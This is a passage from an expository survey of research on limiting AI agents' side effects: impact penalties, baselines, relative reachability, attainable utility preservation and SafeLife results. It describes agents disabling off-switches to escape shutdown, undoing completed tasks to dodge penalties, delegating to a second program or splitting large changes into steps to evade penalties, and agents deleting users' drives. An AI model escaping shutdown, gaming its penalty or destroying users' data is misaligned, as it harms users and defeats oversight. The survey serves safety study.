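# Limiting how far an AI agent's plans reach and how close they come to harm

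## Reach, side effects and closeness to harm: the terms and an example

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to reach a goal, and most of its actions also change things the goal doesn't concern. Limiting an agent's reach means restricting how much of the world and the future its plans affect, so that a badly written goal does less damage. A related line of work tries to prove how near a plan can come to a harmful outcome. Both belong to AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, and both predate present systems. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how to formalise "harm" and how an agent could avoid it without an unmanageable amount of computation. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed avoiding side effects among five practical research problems, and hoped for methods that would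 "prevent or at least bound the incidental harm" an agent does.

### Agents, policies and plans

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of methods by which software learns from reward, describes a loop between an agent and its environment. The agent keeps an internal state and chooses actions using a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state. After each action, the environment sends back an observation, the agent updates its state, and the loop repeats. A plan is a course of action toward a goal. Because a policy can make each step depend on what has happened so far, policies cover plans that adapt as well as fixed lists of steps.

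Most formal work on side effects puts this loop into a Markov decision process, or MDP. The version in Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, is typical. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, a probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the world came to be in that state. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected value of

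r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step *t*. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its face value; with γ at 0.99 it counts for about 0.90. Krakovna and colleagues also assume a special do-nothing action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. And the agent in an MDP sees the whole state of the world, which is a convenience. A real agent sees a small part of it.

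### What a goal leaves out

The standard example comes from Amodei and colleagues. A designer wants a robot to move a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

Suppose that delivering the box earns a reward of 1, that the straight path takes 10 steps and the path around the vase takes 12, and that γ is 0.99. The straight path is worth about 0.904 and the detour about 0.886. The detour is worth 0.018 less, and keeping the vase intact doesn't make up the difference because no term of the objective refers to the vase. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent of this kind might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" at its task.

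The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the agent could also damage the walls or short out electrical sockets, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. People who ask for a box to be moved have many conditions that they don't state. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, gives avoiding scratched furniture and collisions with people as examples of these implicit constraints.

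Side effects can come from gaps in an agent's knowledge as well as from a carelessly written goal. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, stress that an agent's model of its surroundings always omits something. In their example, self-driving cars in Boston were instructed not to run into obstacles, and they stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. The instruction was good, but the cars' model did not include the fact that edging forward would startle the birds.

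A side effect is a change that the agent causes and that is neither required by nor mentioned in its goal. Some damage is a necessary part of the task. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase, which the robot can walk around, with an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. A flat ban on irreversible changes would forbid the omelette however much the user wanted it. Amodei and colleagues concede that an agent doesn't need to avoid side effects that everybody likes. They argue for avoiding side effects in general because the present state of the world partly reflects what people prefer, so an unplanned disturbance is more likely to make things worse. This seems a fair presumption on average, but it may not hold for a particular plan.

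Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, say that measuring how much an agent changes the world requires a default world for comparison, a measure of difference, and a model that predicts what the action will do. The default world is called the baseline, and the resulting number is an impact measure. The baseline is often a world in which the agent does nothing, although other choices exist and give the agent different incentives. "Nothing" is one well-defined action in a toy environment but is much less clear in the real world, as Krakovna said in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. The prediction model matters too, because a usable measure has to count only effects that the agent can foresee. Naiff and Goel observe that lifting a finger may alter the weather and so, eventually, who is born, and that nobody means such things when they ask for few side effects.

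### An agent with a full disk

In one of Weld and Etzioni's scenarios, a software robot has instructions to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds, but its owner then finds that it has deleted irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape. A variant with invented numbers makes the later ideas easier to compare. In this version, a user tells an agent to free disk space, and the agent has four plans.

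| Plan | Task value | Impact | Harm | Probability under a careful human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Delete temporary files | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Delete old backups | 0.8 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| Wipe a shared server | 1.0 | 12 | 1 | 0.001 |

Task value is how well the plan meets the stated goal, from 0 to 1. Impact is the plan's score on some impact measure, with doing nothing as the baseline. Harm is the expected harm, on a scale where 1 means losing everything on the shared server. The last column gives the probability that a careful person with the same job would choose each plan.

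A pure maximiser compares the task values 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 and picks the plan with the largest, which is to wipe the server. It ignores the other three columns. It would make the same choice if that plan's task value were only 0.801, or if its harm were a thousand times greater.

This case would be easy if the designer could write the harm column into the objective. With harm subtracted from task value, one for one, the four plans would score 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 0, and the agent would delete old backups, accepting a little harm for a little more space. But a designer seldom has the harm column, for the same reason that nobody can list every vase in advance. Most researchers who work on reach hope that impact, or the habits of careful people, will be easier to write down and will still rule out the worst plans.

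Agents have deleted data on this scale. The OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, describes a coding tool that erased a photographer's whole D drive. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Anthropic's model Claude for a script to clean up temporary files. Claude tested the script to make sure it could not delete the home directory, but the clean-up step after the test reused a variable name from the test and deleted that directory.

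Both incidents were mistakes, whereas the agent in the table correctly predicts the loss of the server but gives it no weight. This difference matters for the remedy, because a penalty for impact in the agent's objective can deter only the effects that the agent predicts. Such a penalty would therefore have done little for Guillemot.

### Three ways to limit reach

The most direct approach is to limit how much the agent changes. The designer either penalizes the agent for its impact or, as Amodei and colleagues also suggest, gives it a fixed impact budget. With a budget of 2 units, the agent in the example may do nothing or delete temporary files, and it deletes the files.

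A designer can instead shorten the agent's horizon, the number of steps ahead over which it counts consequences. An agent that counts only the next hour gives no weight to benefits that arrive next month, such as those from collecting passwords to other machines in case they prove useful. But the same cut-off also excludes delayed harm, such as the loss of data when an original fails after its backup was deleted. A short horizon limits what the agent plans for but not how long the effects of its actions last. It also doesn't distinguish between the four plans in the table if all of them free their space at once.

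The remaining approach limits how far the agent departs from a trusted policy, one whose rate of harm people already accept. This is usually imitation of careful humans. Amodei and colleagues propose a version of this idea, which starts from a policy that is safe but not very good at the task and improves it. In the example, an agent that draws its plan at random from the last column achieves an average task value of about 0.32 and causes an average harm of about 0.011. The maximiser always does what the careful human does once in a thousand times. Its task value is 1.0 and its harm is 1, which is roughly three times the value and ninety times the harm.

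None of these limits refers to harm itself, and two actions with the same reach can do different amounts of harm. On AXRP, Krakovna discussed an example by the researcher Stuart Armstrong in which an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water was ordinary, but it is a loss if the water was special in some way, even though the bucket moves the same way. Krakovna thought it was probably impossible to build a useful impact measure without any information about what people value. A designer who limits reach instead of harm may therefore have less to specify, but will probably still need to specify something about what people value.

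### Three measures of closeness to harm

"Close to harm" can mean a distance, a probability or an expected amount, and results about one do not automatically apply to the others.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies control theory to guardrails, the checks between an AI system and the actions it proposes. The paper measures the smallest distance the agent ever reaches from failure, starting from a given state and doing its best to avoid failing. A negative value means that the agent will fail whatever it does.

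*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) defines harm as the violation of a safety constraint. Its guardrail rejects any action whose probability of violating the constraint is too high. The guardrail treats small and catastrophic violations alike unless the constraint distinguishes between them.

An expected amount takes size into account by multiplying the harm of each outcome by its probability and adding up the products. It doesn't show how the harm is spread across outcomes. The 0.1 for deleting old backups could be a certain, minor loss or one chance in ten of a loss as bad as wiping the server, and many people would regard those as different risks.

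Probability and expected amount can be related by simple bounds. If the expected harm is *E*, the probability of a harm of size *h* or more is at most *E*/*h*. This is Markov's inequality, and it requires only that harm is never negative. So for the old backups, the probability of a loss of size 1 is at most 0.1. If harm has a maximum *M* and the probability of any harm is *p*, the expected harm is at most *pM*. Without a maximum, a small probability is compatible with an expected harm of any size. Distance can't be converted into either quantity without knowing how the agent behaves. An agent may spend years one command away from wiping a server and never issue that command.

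### Upper and lower bounds

An upper bound is a proven maximum for the harm a plan can cause, and a lower bound is a proven minimum. Suppose a company will tolerate an expected harm of up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It can run a plan with an upper bound of 0.02, and it should drop a plan with a lower bound of 0.08. If the lower bound is 0.01 and the upper bound is 0.6, the company can't tell whether the plan is acceptable. A lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 are always correct but useless, because they cover the whole scale. A lower bound can also apply to every plan at once. For example, if a car is moving too fast to stop before a wall, no plan can reduce the harm below some minimum.

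Every such proof starts from assumptions, and the bound is guaranteed only when they hold. The upper bound in the *Bayesian Oracle* work, for example, is like the highest prediction from a committee whose members each hold a different theory of the world and predict the probability of harm from an action. That prediction is guaranteed to be at least as high as the true probability only if a member holds the correct theory. Otherwise, it may be far too low.

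The definition of harm is also an assumption. The theorems in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) concern an event that the designer specifies as harmful. They limit the probability that training produces a predictor which, even behind its guardrail, raises the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that something happens and the probability that it does not.) The specification need not be perfect, according to the paper, but the theorems do not cover damage outside the specified event.

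Weld and Etzioni's own remedy for the full disk depends on strong assumptions. Their planner accepts constraints such as "never delete a file that is not on tape", and it tests each action against every constraint before adding it to the plan. If a deletion would violate the constraint, the planner can arrange to archive the file first or look for another way to free the space. A finished plan provably respects every constraint, provided that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state of the world, nothing except the agent changes anything, and every action has entirely predictable effects. All of these assumptions can fail on a shared server. Other people save files while the agent is planning, and a tape that the catalogue lists as good may be unreadable. Weld and Etzioni named how to weaken these assumptions as the most important question they had left open.

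## Penalising change to the world: relative reachability and attainable utility

An agent that loses reward whenever it changes the world has a reason to leave alone the things its goal doesn't mention. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave this idea a general form. Their agent maximises

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures impact, and μ sets the price of a unit of impact. They require u to have a maximum that isn't too hard to approach. Otherwise the agent could always pay for more impact by making more paperclips, or more of whatever else u rewards. For the agent with the full disk, a μ of 0.2 gives the four plans scores of 0, 0.4, 0.2 and −1.4, so the agent deletes the temporary files and leaves the backups and the server alone.

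Using R in a real agent requires defining it, and most of the research has gone into this. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI is on with the world in which it never came on. To give the "off" world some probability, they imagine the start signal crossing an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They then describe each world by millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of measurements has one probability with the AI on and another with it off, and R is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all combinations. They hope that no agent could gain great power without disturbing some of the measurements.

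This R would be large for an AI that steers the world into one particular state, because the probability of that state would rise from almost 0 to almost 1. It could be very small for an AI that scrambles the world. Suppose that a million combinations are equally likely without the AI, and a completely different million are equally likely with it. Each probability changes by only one in a million, so R is 0.000001 even though none of the original combinations can still occur. Armstrong and Levinstein allow that softer versions of the maximum could work, and they sketch other measures. One takes a large set of utility functions and finds the largest difference that having the AI on makes to the expected value of any of them. This measure is closely related to the attainable-utility penalty that other researchers later tested.

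### What to compare the world with

Krakovna and colleagues separated two choices that go into any such penalty. At each step their agent receives

r − β·d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has reached, s′ is the baseline state, and d is a deviation measure, which turns the difference between the two states into a number. The factor β does the same job as μ. The two choices cause different faults, and a badly chosen baseline can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty at all.

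The starting state is the simplest baseline. In one small grid environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who will eat it. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the sushi. But once the sushi is eaten, the world can't return to its starting state, so an agent penalised for departing from that state can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. An agent with no penalty mostly left the sushi alone.

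Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to stop the meal. This baseline has a different fault, called offsetting. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns its reward for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. To remove that deviation, the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

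Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which removes this incentive. It compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, starting from the agent's current state. The agent is penalised once, when it rescues the vase, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue.

A comparison over a single step misses delayed effects. If the agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Inaction rollouts fix this by simulating the future twice, once from the state after the action and once from the state after doing nothing, with the agent idle in both simulations. The vase breaks only in the first, and the agent is penalised for the difference when it places the vase on the belt.

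Even with rollouts, an agent can lack a reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a shopping trip. The agent has to open the front door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the breakage is the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. The inaction baseline that runs from the start does give the agent a reason to close the door, and the paper recommends returning to that baseline.

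That brings back the problem of the agent that returns its rescued vase to the belt. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) distinguish effects that are a means to the task from effects that are its purpose. The agent should close a door it opened to go shopping, but it should leave the rescued vase intact because saving the vase was the task. They report a proposal by Krakovna and colleagues to keep rewarding the agent for every step in which the task stays done, and they object that this gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. Some tasks also have no finished state to reward. Lindner and colleagues regard offsetting as unsolved, and the examples support them, since telling a means from a result requires knowing why somebody wanted the task done.

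### How to measure the difference

An early deviation measure was the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᵣᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γᵣ at 0.99, a state five steps away has a reachability of about 0.95, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline.

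This penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking one vase is penalised as heavily as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a box that blocks the agent's way. On the short route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it sideways and could push it back later. But the agent would then be standing on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting arrangement on either route. Both routes therefore carry the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the short one.

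Relative reachability was designed to fix this. It takes the average loss of reachability over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where |S| is the number of states and x runs over all of them. A box in the corner rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else, so the short route now costs more.

The penalty grows with the amount of damage, but not in proportion to it. In a room with a hundred vases, each intact or broken, and with no discounting, breaking one vase makes half of all possible arrangements unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second makes half of the remaining arrangements unreachable, which raises the penalty to 0.75. After ten vases the penalty is about 0.999, so breaking the other ninety would add less than 0.001. An agent that has to break ten vases for its task would have almost no reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues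 suggest giving some states more weight than others, with weights learned from people, which could correct the imbalance.

### Attainable utility

Turner and colleagues measured an agent's impact by the goals it can achieve rather than the states it can reach. They assume that a designer writes a reward function, sees what goes wrong and corrects it. A correction comes too late if the agent has already destroyed what the correct goal requires. The designer doesn't know the correct goal in advance, but an agent that stays able to pursue many other goals may stay able to pursue that one too.

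The designer therefore supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from Rᵢ after taking action a in state s. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalty is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s), with SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

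The scale is the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing now. Dividing by it makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. The method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP).

The agent with the full disk shows how the calculation works. Suppose it has three auxiliary goals, with these invented values:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Delete temporary files | Delete old backups |
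|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a lost file | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Store a large new dataset | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Send the weekly report | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The scale is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 2.0. Deleting the backups changes the three values by 0.8, 0.4 and 0, so the penalty is 1.2, or 0.6 after division by the scale. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' work, this subtracts about 0.40 from the plan's task value of 0.8, leaving about 0.40. Deleting the temporary files changes only one value, by 0.1, which leaves about 0.57 of that plan's 0.6, so the agent deletes the temporary files.

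A third of the penalty for deleting the backups comes from the agent becoming better able to store a dataset, which seems perverse when the user asked for more space. Turner and colleagues count gains so that the agent is penalised for escaping shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the agent's shutdown, escaping increases its ability to achieve almost everything, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. In an off-switch environment, Krakovna and colleagues found that, with the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone. They also note that an agent penalised for every change has more trouble bringing about the changes people want.

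The off-switch example also shows why AUP needs rollouts. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that will shut down unless it presses "disable" within two steps, and whose only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. With γ at 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. They value waiting one step at 249, so the penalty for pressing the button is 1. By their stated rules it should arguably be 0, since an agent that waits can still press the button on the second step. Either penalty is tiny compared with the 250 difference between staying on forever and shutting down. If the rollouts extend far enough for the idle agent to shut down, the penalty reflects the full difference.

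### Results in small grids

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of three baselines and three deviation measures in the sushi, vase and box environments. Their agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, with 20 random seeds for each combination. Relative reachability and attainable utility did well in all three environments with the stepwise baseline, as did undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline. The simple unreachability penalty failed in the box environment with every baseline.

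The test conditions were favourable. The agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. For each penalty and environment, Krakovna and colleagues also tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure that included safety and was hidden from the agent. A designer who had such a measure for the real world could use it directly as the reward.

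Turner and colleagues tested their agent on five grids. The agent should avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person who paces back and forth, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. By default, it had 30 random auxiliary goals. They also changed one design choice at a time to see which mattered.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
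|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, no rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

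The relative reachability agent counted only losses and used the inaction baseline, and it failed only the two grids where those choices should cause failure. Turner and colleagues expect it to pass all five with their baseline and with gains counted. The table is therefore evidence about baselines and about counting gains, but it provides little evidence about whether goals are a better basis for the penalty than states.

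The more surprising result was that five random auxiliary goals, none related to crates, were enough to keep the agent from pushing the crate into a corner. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve most others. That is plausible in a grid with one movable object, where pushing the crate into a corner affects about half of what could happen.

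The penalty can also stop the agent from doing useful work. When the agent reaches its goal and the episode ends, it can no longer achieve any auxiliary goal, so the penalty equals the scale. The agent then receives 1 − λ for finishing, so it never finishes if λ is above 1.

### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a harder test out of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid come to life or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns on blue squares or for removing red cells. Green patterns earn it no points, but many are fragile, and a careless agent destroys them. Some boards contain spawners, which produce new yellow cells at random. A computer generates the boards, so an agent can't memorise one safe route.

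To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley run the board for 1,000 more steps after the agent has finished, and do the same for a copy that the agent never touched. For each board, they average where the cells of each colour lie, then compute how much moving, adding or removing of cells it would take to turn one average into the other. They average over many states because two runs of a random board never match exactly.

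The baseline agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Some also received a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table shows averages over 100 boards per task, on a scale where 1 is the most the agent could complete or disturb.

| Task | Penalty per cell | Task completed | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
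|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| Build, no spawners | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| Remove, no spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| Remove, no spawners | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| Remove, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Remove, with spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |

On boards without spawners, the penalty made the agent somewhat safer but slightly reduced its performance. The last row shows the sushi problem on a larger scale. New yellow cells move the board away from its starting state, so the agent destroyed them. The yellow score rose from 0.09, about what chance produces, to 0.91, and the average episode grew from 131 steps to 988. In a separate navigation task, the agent without a penalty reached the exit 64% of the time. A penalty of only 0.1 cut that to 6.7% and did not reduce the side effects.

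Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP in SafeLife. Random goals over billions of states would be too hard to learn, so they used a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to maximise this reward and the last 3.9 million learning the real task under the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. In this version the penalty has no scale and is an average over the auxiliary goals.

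The experiments compared five agents: AUP; a variant of AUP that replaced the compressed number with a random projection of the screen; PPO and another standard algorithm, both without a penalty; and PPO with a penalty for changed cells. For most tasks, each agent trained on four generated sets of eight boards, with five random seeds per set.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
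|---|---|---|
| Build, few green patterns | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Build, many green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Build, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

AUP's most impressive result is on the boards with spawners, because the simple penalty for changed cells failed there and its agent usually earned no reward. On the boards without spawners, that penalty limited side effects about as well as AUP or better, though its agent earned less reward.

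These figures come from the boards the agents trained on. In separate runs on the easiest building task, Turner and colleagues gave the agent a new board in every episode. Side effects tended to rise with the variety of boards, but even the worst AUP setting had fewer than PPO.

It is less clear why the method works. In the small grids, more auxiliary goals had led to fewer side effects, but in SafeLife one goal worked well and four or eight worked poorly, which surprised Turner and colleagues. They suspect that the penalty may have helped the agent learn its main task, since AUP sometimes learned faster than PPO. If so, part of the improvement may have little to do with preserving options. At high values of λ, the agent stopped moving entirely.

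### Future tasks and other agents' plans

In the 2020 paper with the shopping trip, Krakovna and colleagues derive a penalty for side effects from the idea that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If the agent breaks a vase, it can't later put flowers in it. Their agent therefore earns extra reward for being able to complete a random future task, where each task is to reach a particular state. A task that would take n more steps is worth γⁿ.

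On its own, this reward gives the agent a reason to take food away from people, because a future task might involve the food. The paper removes that reason by adding an imaginary second agent that has done nothing since the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents could have completed it. If the real agent is 3 steps from the target and the idle one is 5 steps away, the credit is γ⁵. If the idle agent could never reach the target because somebody has eaten the food, the credit is 0 whatever the real agent does.

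This supports a proof, limited to worlds without chance, that the agent has no incentive to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues say that an agent has such an incentive if, with no task to perform, it could earn more of the extra reward by some other policy than by following the baseline. In a world without chance, the credit for each task is the smaller of the real agent's value and the idle agent's, so it can't exceed the idle agent's value. An agent that does nothing achieves exactly that value, so doing nothing is the best policy for an agent without a task.

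In grid tests, an exact version of the method with the baseline caused no side effects and no interference wherever it could run, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural network approximation handled that puzzle and averaged about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

All the measures so far concern what the agent could still do, whereas *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, measures what others could still do. The paper uses classical planning, which assumes, as Weld and Etzioni's planner did, that every action has predictable results. In one example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it crosses. Animals can't cross the oil, but a beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain.

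If the truck drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals and scores 3. It can clean up to three squares, and a plan that uses this ability blocks only the route to the wood and scores 1. Klassen and colleagues also count the individual plans that others can no longer carry out. The plan that uses cleaning then scores 2, because it also blocks the raccoon's original route to the fountain, though the raccoon can still get there another way. Blocking a goal always blocks every plan for reaching it, so the second count is stricter.

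The goals can carry weights, and if the weights are probabilities, the score is a probability too. Suppose each of the three animal goals is equally likely to be the next one anybody pursues. The truck is then certain to block that goal if it takes the direct route, and has a one in three chance of blocking it under the cleaner plan. Unlike a count of changed cells, this number measures closeness to a kind of harm. Calculating it requires a list of the other agents, their possible goals and how likely each goal is. The model also assumes that the other agents act only after the truck has finished.

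### Objections and replies

Lindner and colleagues share Krakovna's doubt about impact measures that contain no information about what people value. They imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen, and a heavier penalty would only make it shut the plant down. AUP partly addresses this problem, since the designer can choose auxiliary goals that depend on what people care about, such as clean water. But the designer is then specifying values again, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Random goals worked in the small grids, but every side effect there closed off options in an obvious way, so those results don't show that random goals would work elsewhere. A robot may be able to do everything it could do before, whether the gas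 it releases is toxic or harmless.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. An agent that stops steering on a motorway will probably crash, so an inaction baseline includes the crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee inside, since the default outcome is a wreck. Rollouts have the same problem because they assume the agent does nothing after its action. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a robot considering a jump has to assume that it will do nothing to control its landing.

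Krakovna and colleagues (2020) reply that the baseline should represent what happens by default, whether or not that is safe. Bad outcomes of the default are not the agent's doing, so they are not side effects. This definition is consistent, but it does not protect the passengers when the default outcome would harm them. A designer could instead use a safe policy as the baseline, such as following the road, but would have to write one for each kind of task.

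Chaos is another problem, because almost any action could have large effects that nobody foresees, just as lifting a finger could alter the weather. A penalty that counted these effects would forbid almost everything. Armstrong and Levinstein instead compare probabilities as they stand before the action. Suppose an AI's choice of breakfast for one voter swings a close election in a way nobody could have predicted. The choice did not change either candidate's predicted chance of winning, so the penalty is zero.

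This works only while the agent can't predict the effect. Lindner and colleagues note that a more capable agent foresees more of the consequences of ordinary actions, and so has more reason to do nothing. If the designer lowers the penalty until the agent acts again, it may also do real damage. They recommend comparing probabilities averaged over all outside disturbances, and in 2021 they knew of no penalty that did this. The SafeLife score does something similar by averaging over 1,000 states, but Wainwright and Eckersley designed it for testing and warn against training on it.

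An agent might also avoid the penalty by spreading a large change over many small steps. The basic AUP penalty resists this if the world changes only when the agent acts. Each step's penalty is the change it makes in the auxiliary values, and these penalties add up to at least the penalty for making the whole change at once (ignoring the discounting of later penalties). Dividing by the scale weakens this protection, because the scale grows with the agent's abilities. If an agent increases its total ability about a thousandfold in a single step, the scaled penalty is about 1,000. If it instead doubles its ability ten times, each doubling adds about 1, for a total of about 10. The SafeLife version avoids this problem because it has no scale, but it depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

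Delegation is harder to rule out. AUP measures the agent's own abilities, so an agent could start a second program that changes a great deal elsewhere without changing those abilities. Rollouts would include what the second program does, but AUP would penalise the agent only for effects on its auxiliary goals within the simulated period. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in the SafeLife paper that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect.

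Armstrong and Levinstein consider how the decisions of many low-impact AIs could add up to a large impact. In one example, they use this effect deliberately to deflect an asteroid with a laser. One AI supplies the laser's horizontal coordinate and another supplies the vertical one. Each acts as if the other were switched off, so each expects the laser to miss and its own impact to be low, but together they deflect the asteroid. To prevent unwanted combinations, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, though they call this a patch and not a general solution. They also worry that an AI could alter the part of itself that estimates R. An agent committed to low impact should keep that estimate accurate, but they don't find this argument fully reassuring.

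### What the proofs cover

The theorems in this work establish very little about harm. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues prove that their learning algorithm converges, and that rescaling the auxiliary rewards makes no difference if the penalty is divided by the penalty for some mild action. Krakovna and colleagues' theorem on future tasks rules out one bad incentive but doesn't limit the damage an agent can do.

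The SafeLife paper by Turner and colleagues contains the closest thing to a bound. Suppose the agent can certainly get from state s to state s′ in k₁ steps and back again in k₂. Then for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, the best achievable total differs between the two states by at most

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), where k is the larger of k₁ and k₂

This is because the agent can travel from the worse state to the better one and carry on from there, so it loses at most the reward it misses on the way. With γ at 0.97, the largest possible total is about 33. The difference between the two states is at most 1 if each is one step from the other, and at most about 8.8 if the longer of the two trips between them takes ten steps.

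This upper bound holds for the designer's true reward even though nobody has written it down, which is what an impact measure needs. But it applies only when the agent can undo its actions with certainty, and the worst harms are the ones nobody can undo. It also covers only what remains achievable afterwards, not what people suffer before the agent puts things right.

No theorem in these papers shows that an irreversible action with a small AUP penalty causes only a small loss of true value. If wiping the shared server leaves every auxiliary value unchanged, the penalty for wiping it is zero, however large λ is.

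## How strong an impact penalty must be to exclude a catastrophe

Every impact penalty has a weight, and a weight that is too small does not restrain the agent. In a small grid, the designer can try several weights and keep the best. An agent with access to a real server might wipe it during the first trial, so the designer must choose the weight beforehand. Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation with his colleagues, proved a theorem for this purpose in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (2020), which he published under his online name, TurnTrout.

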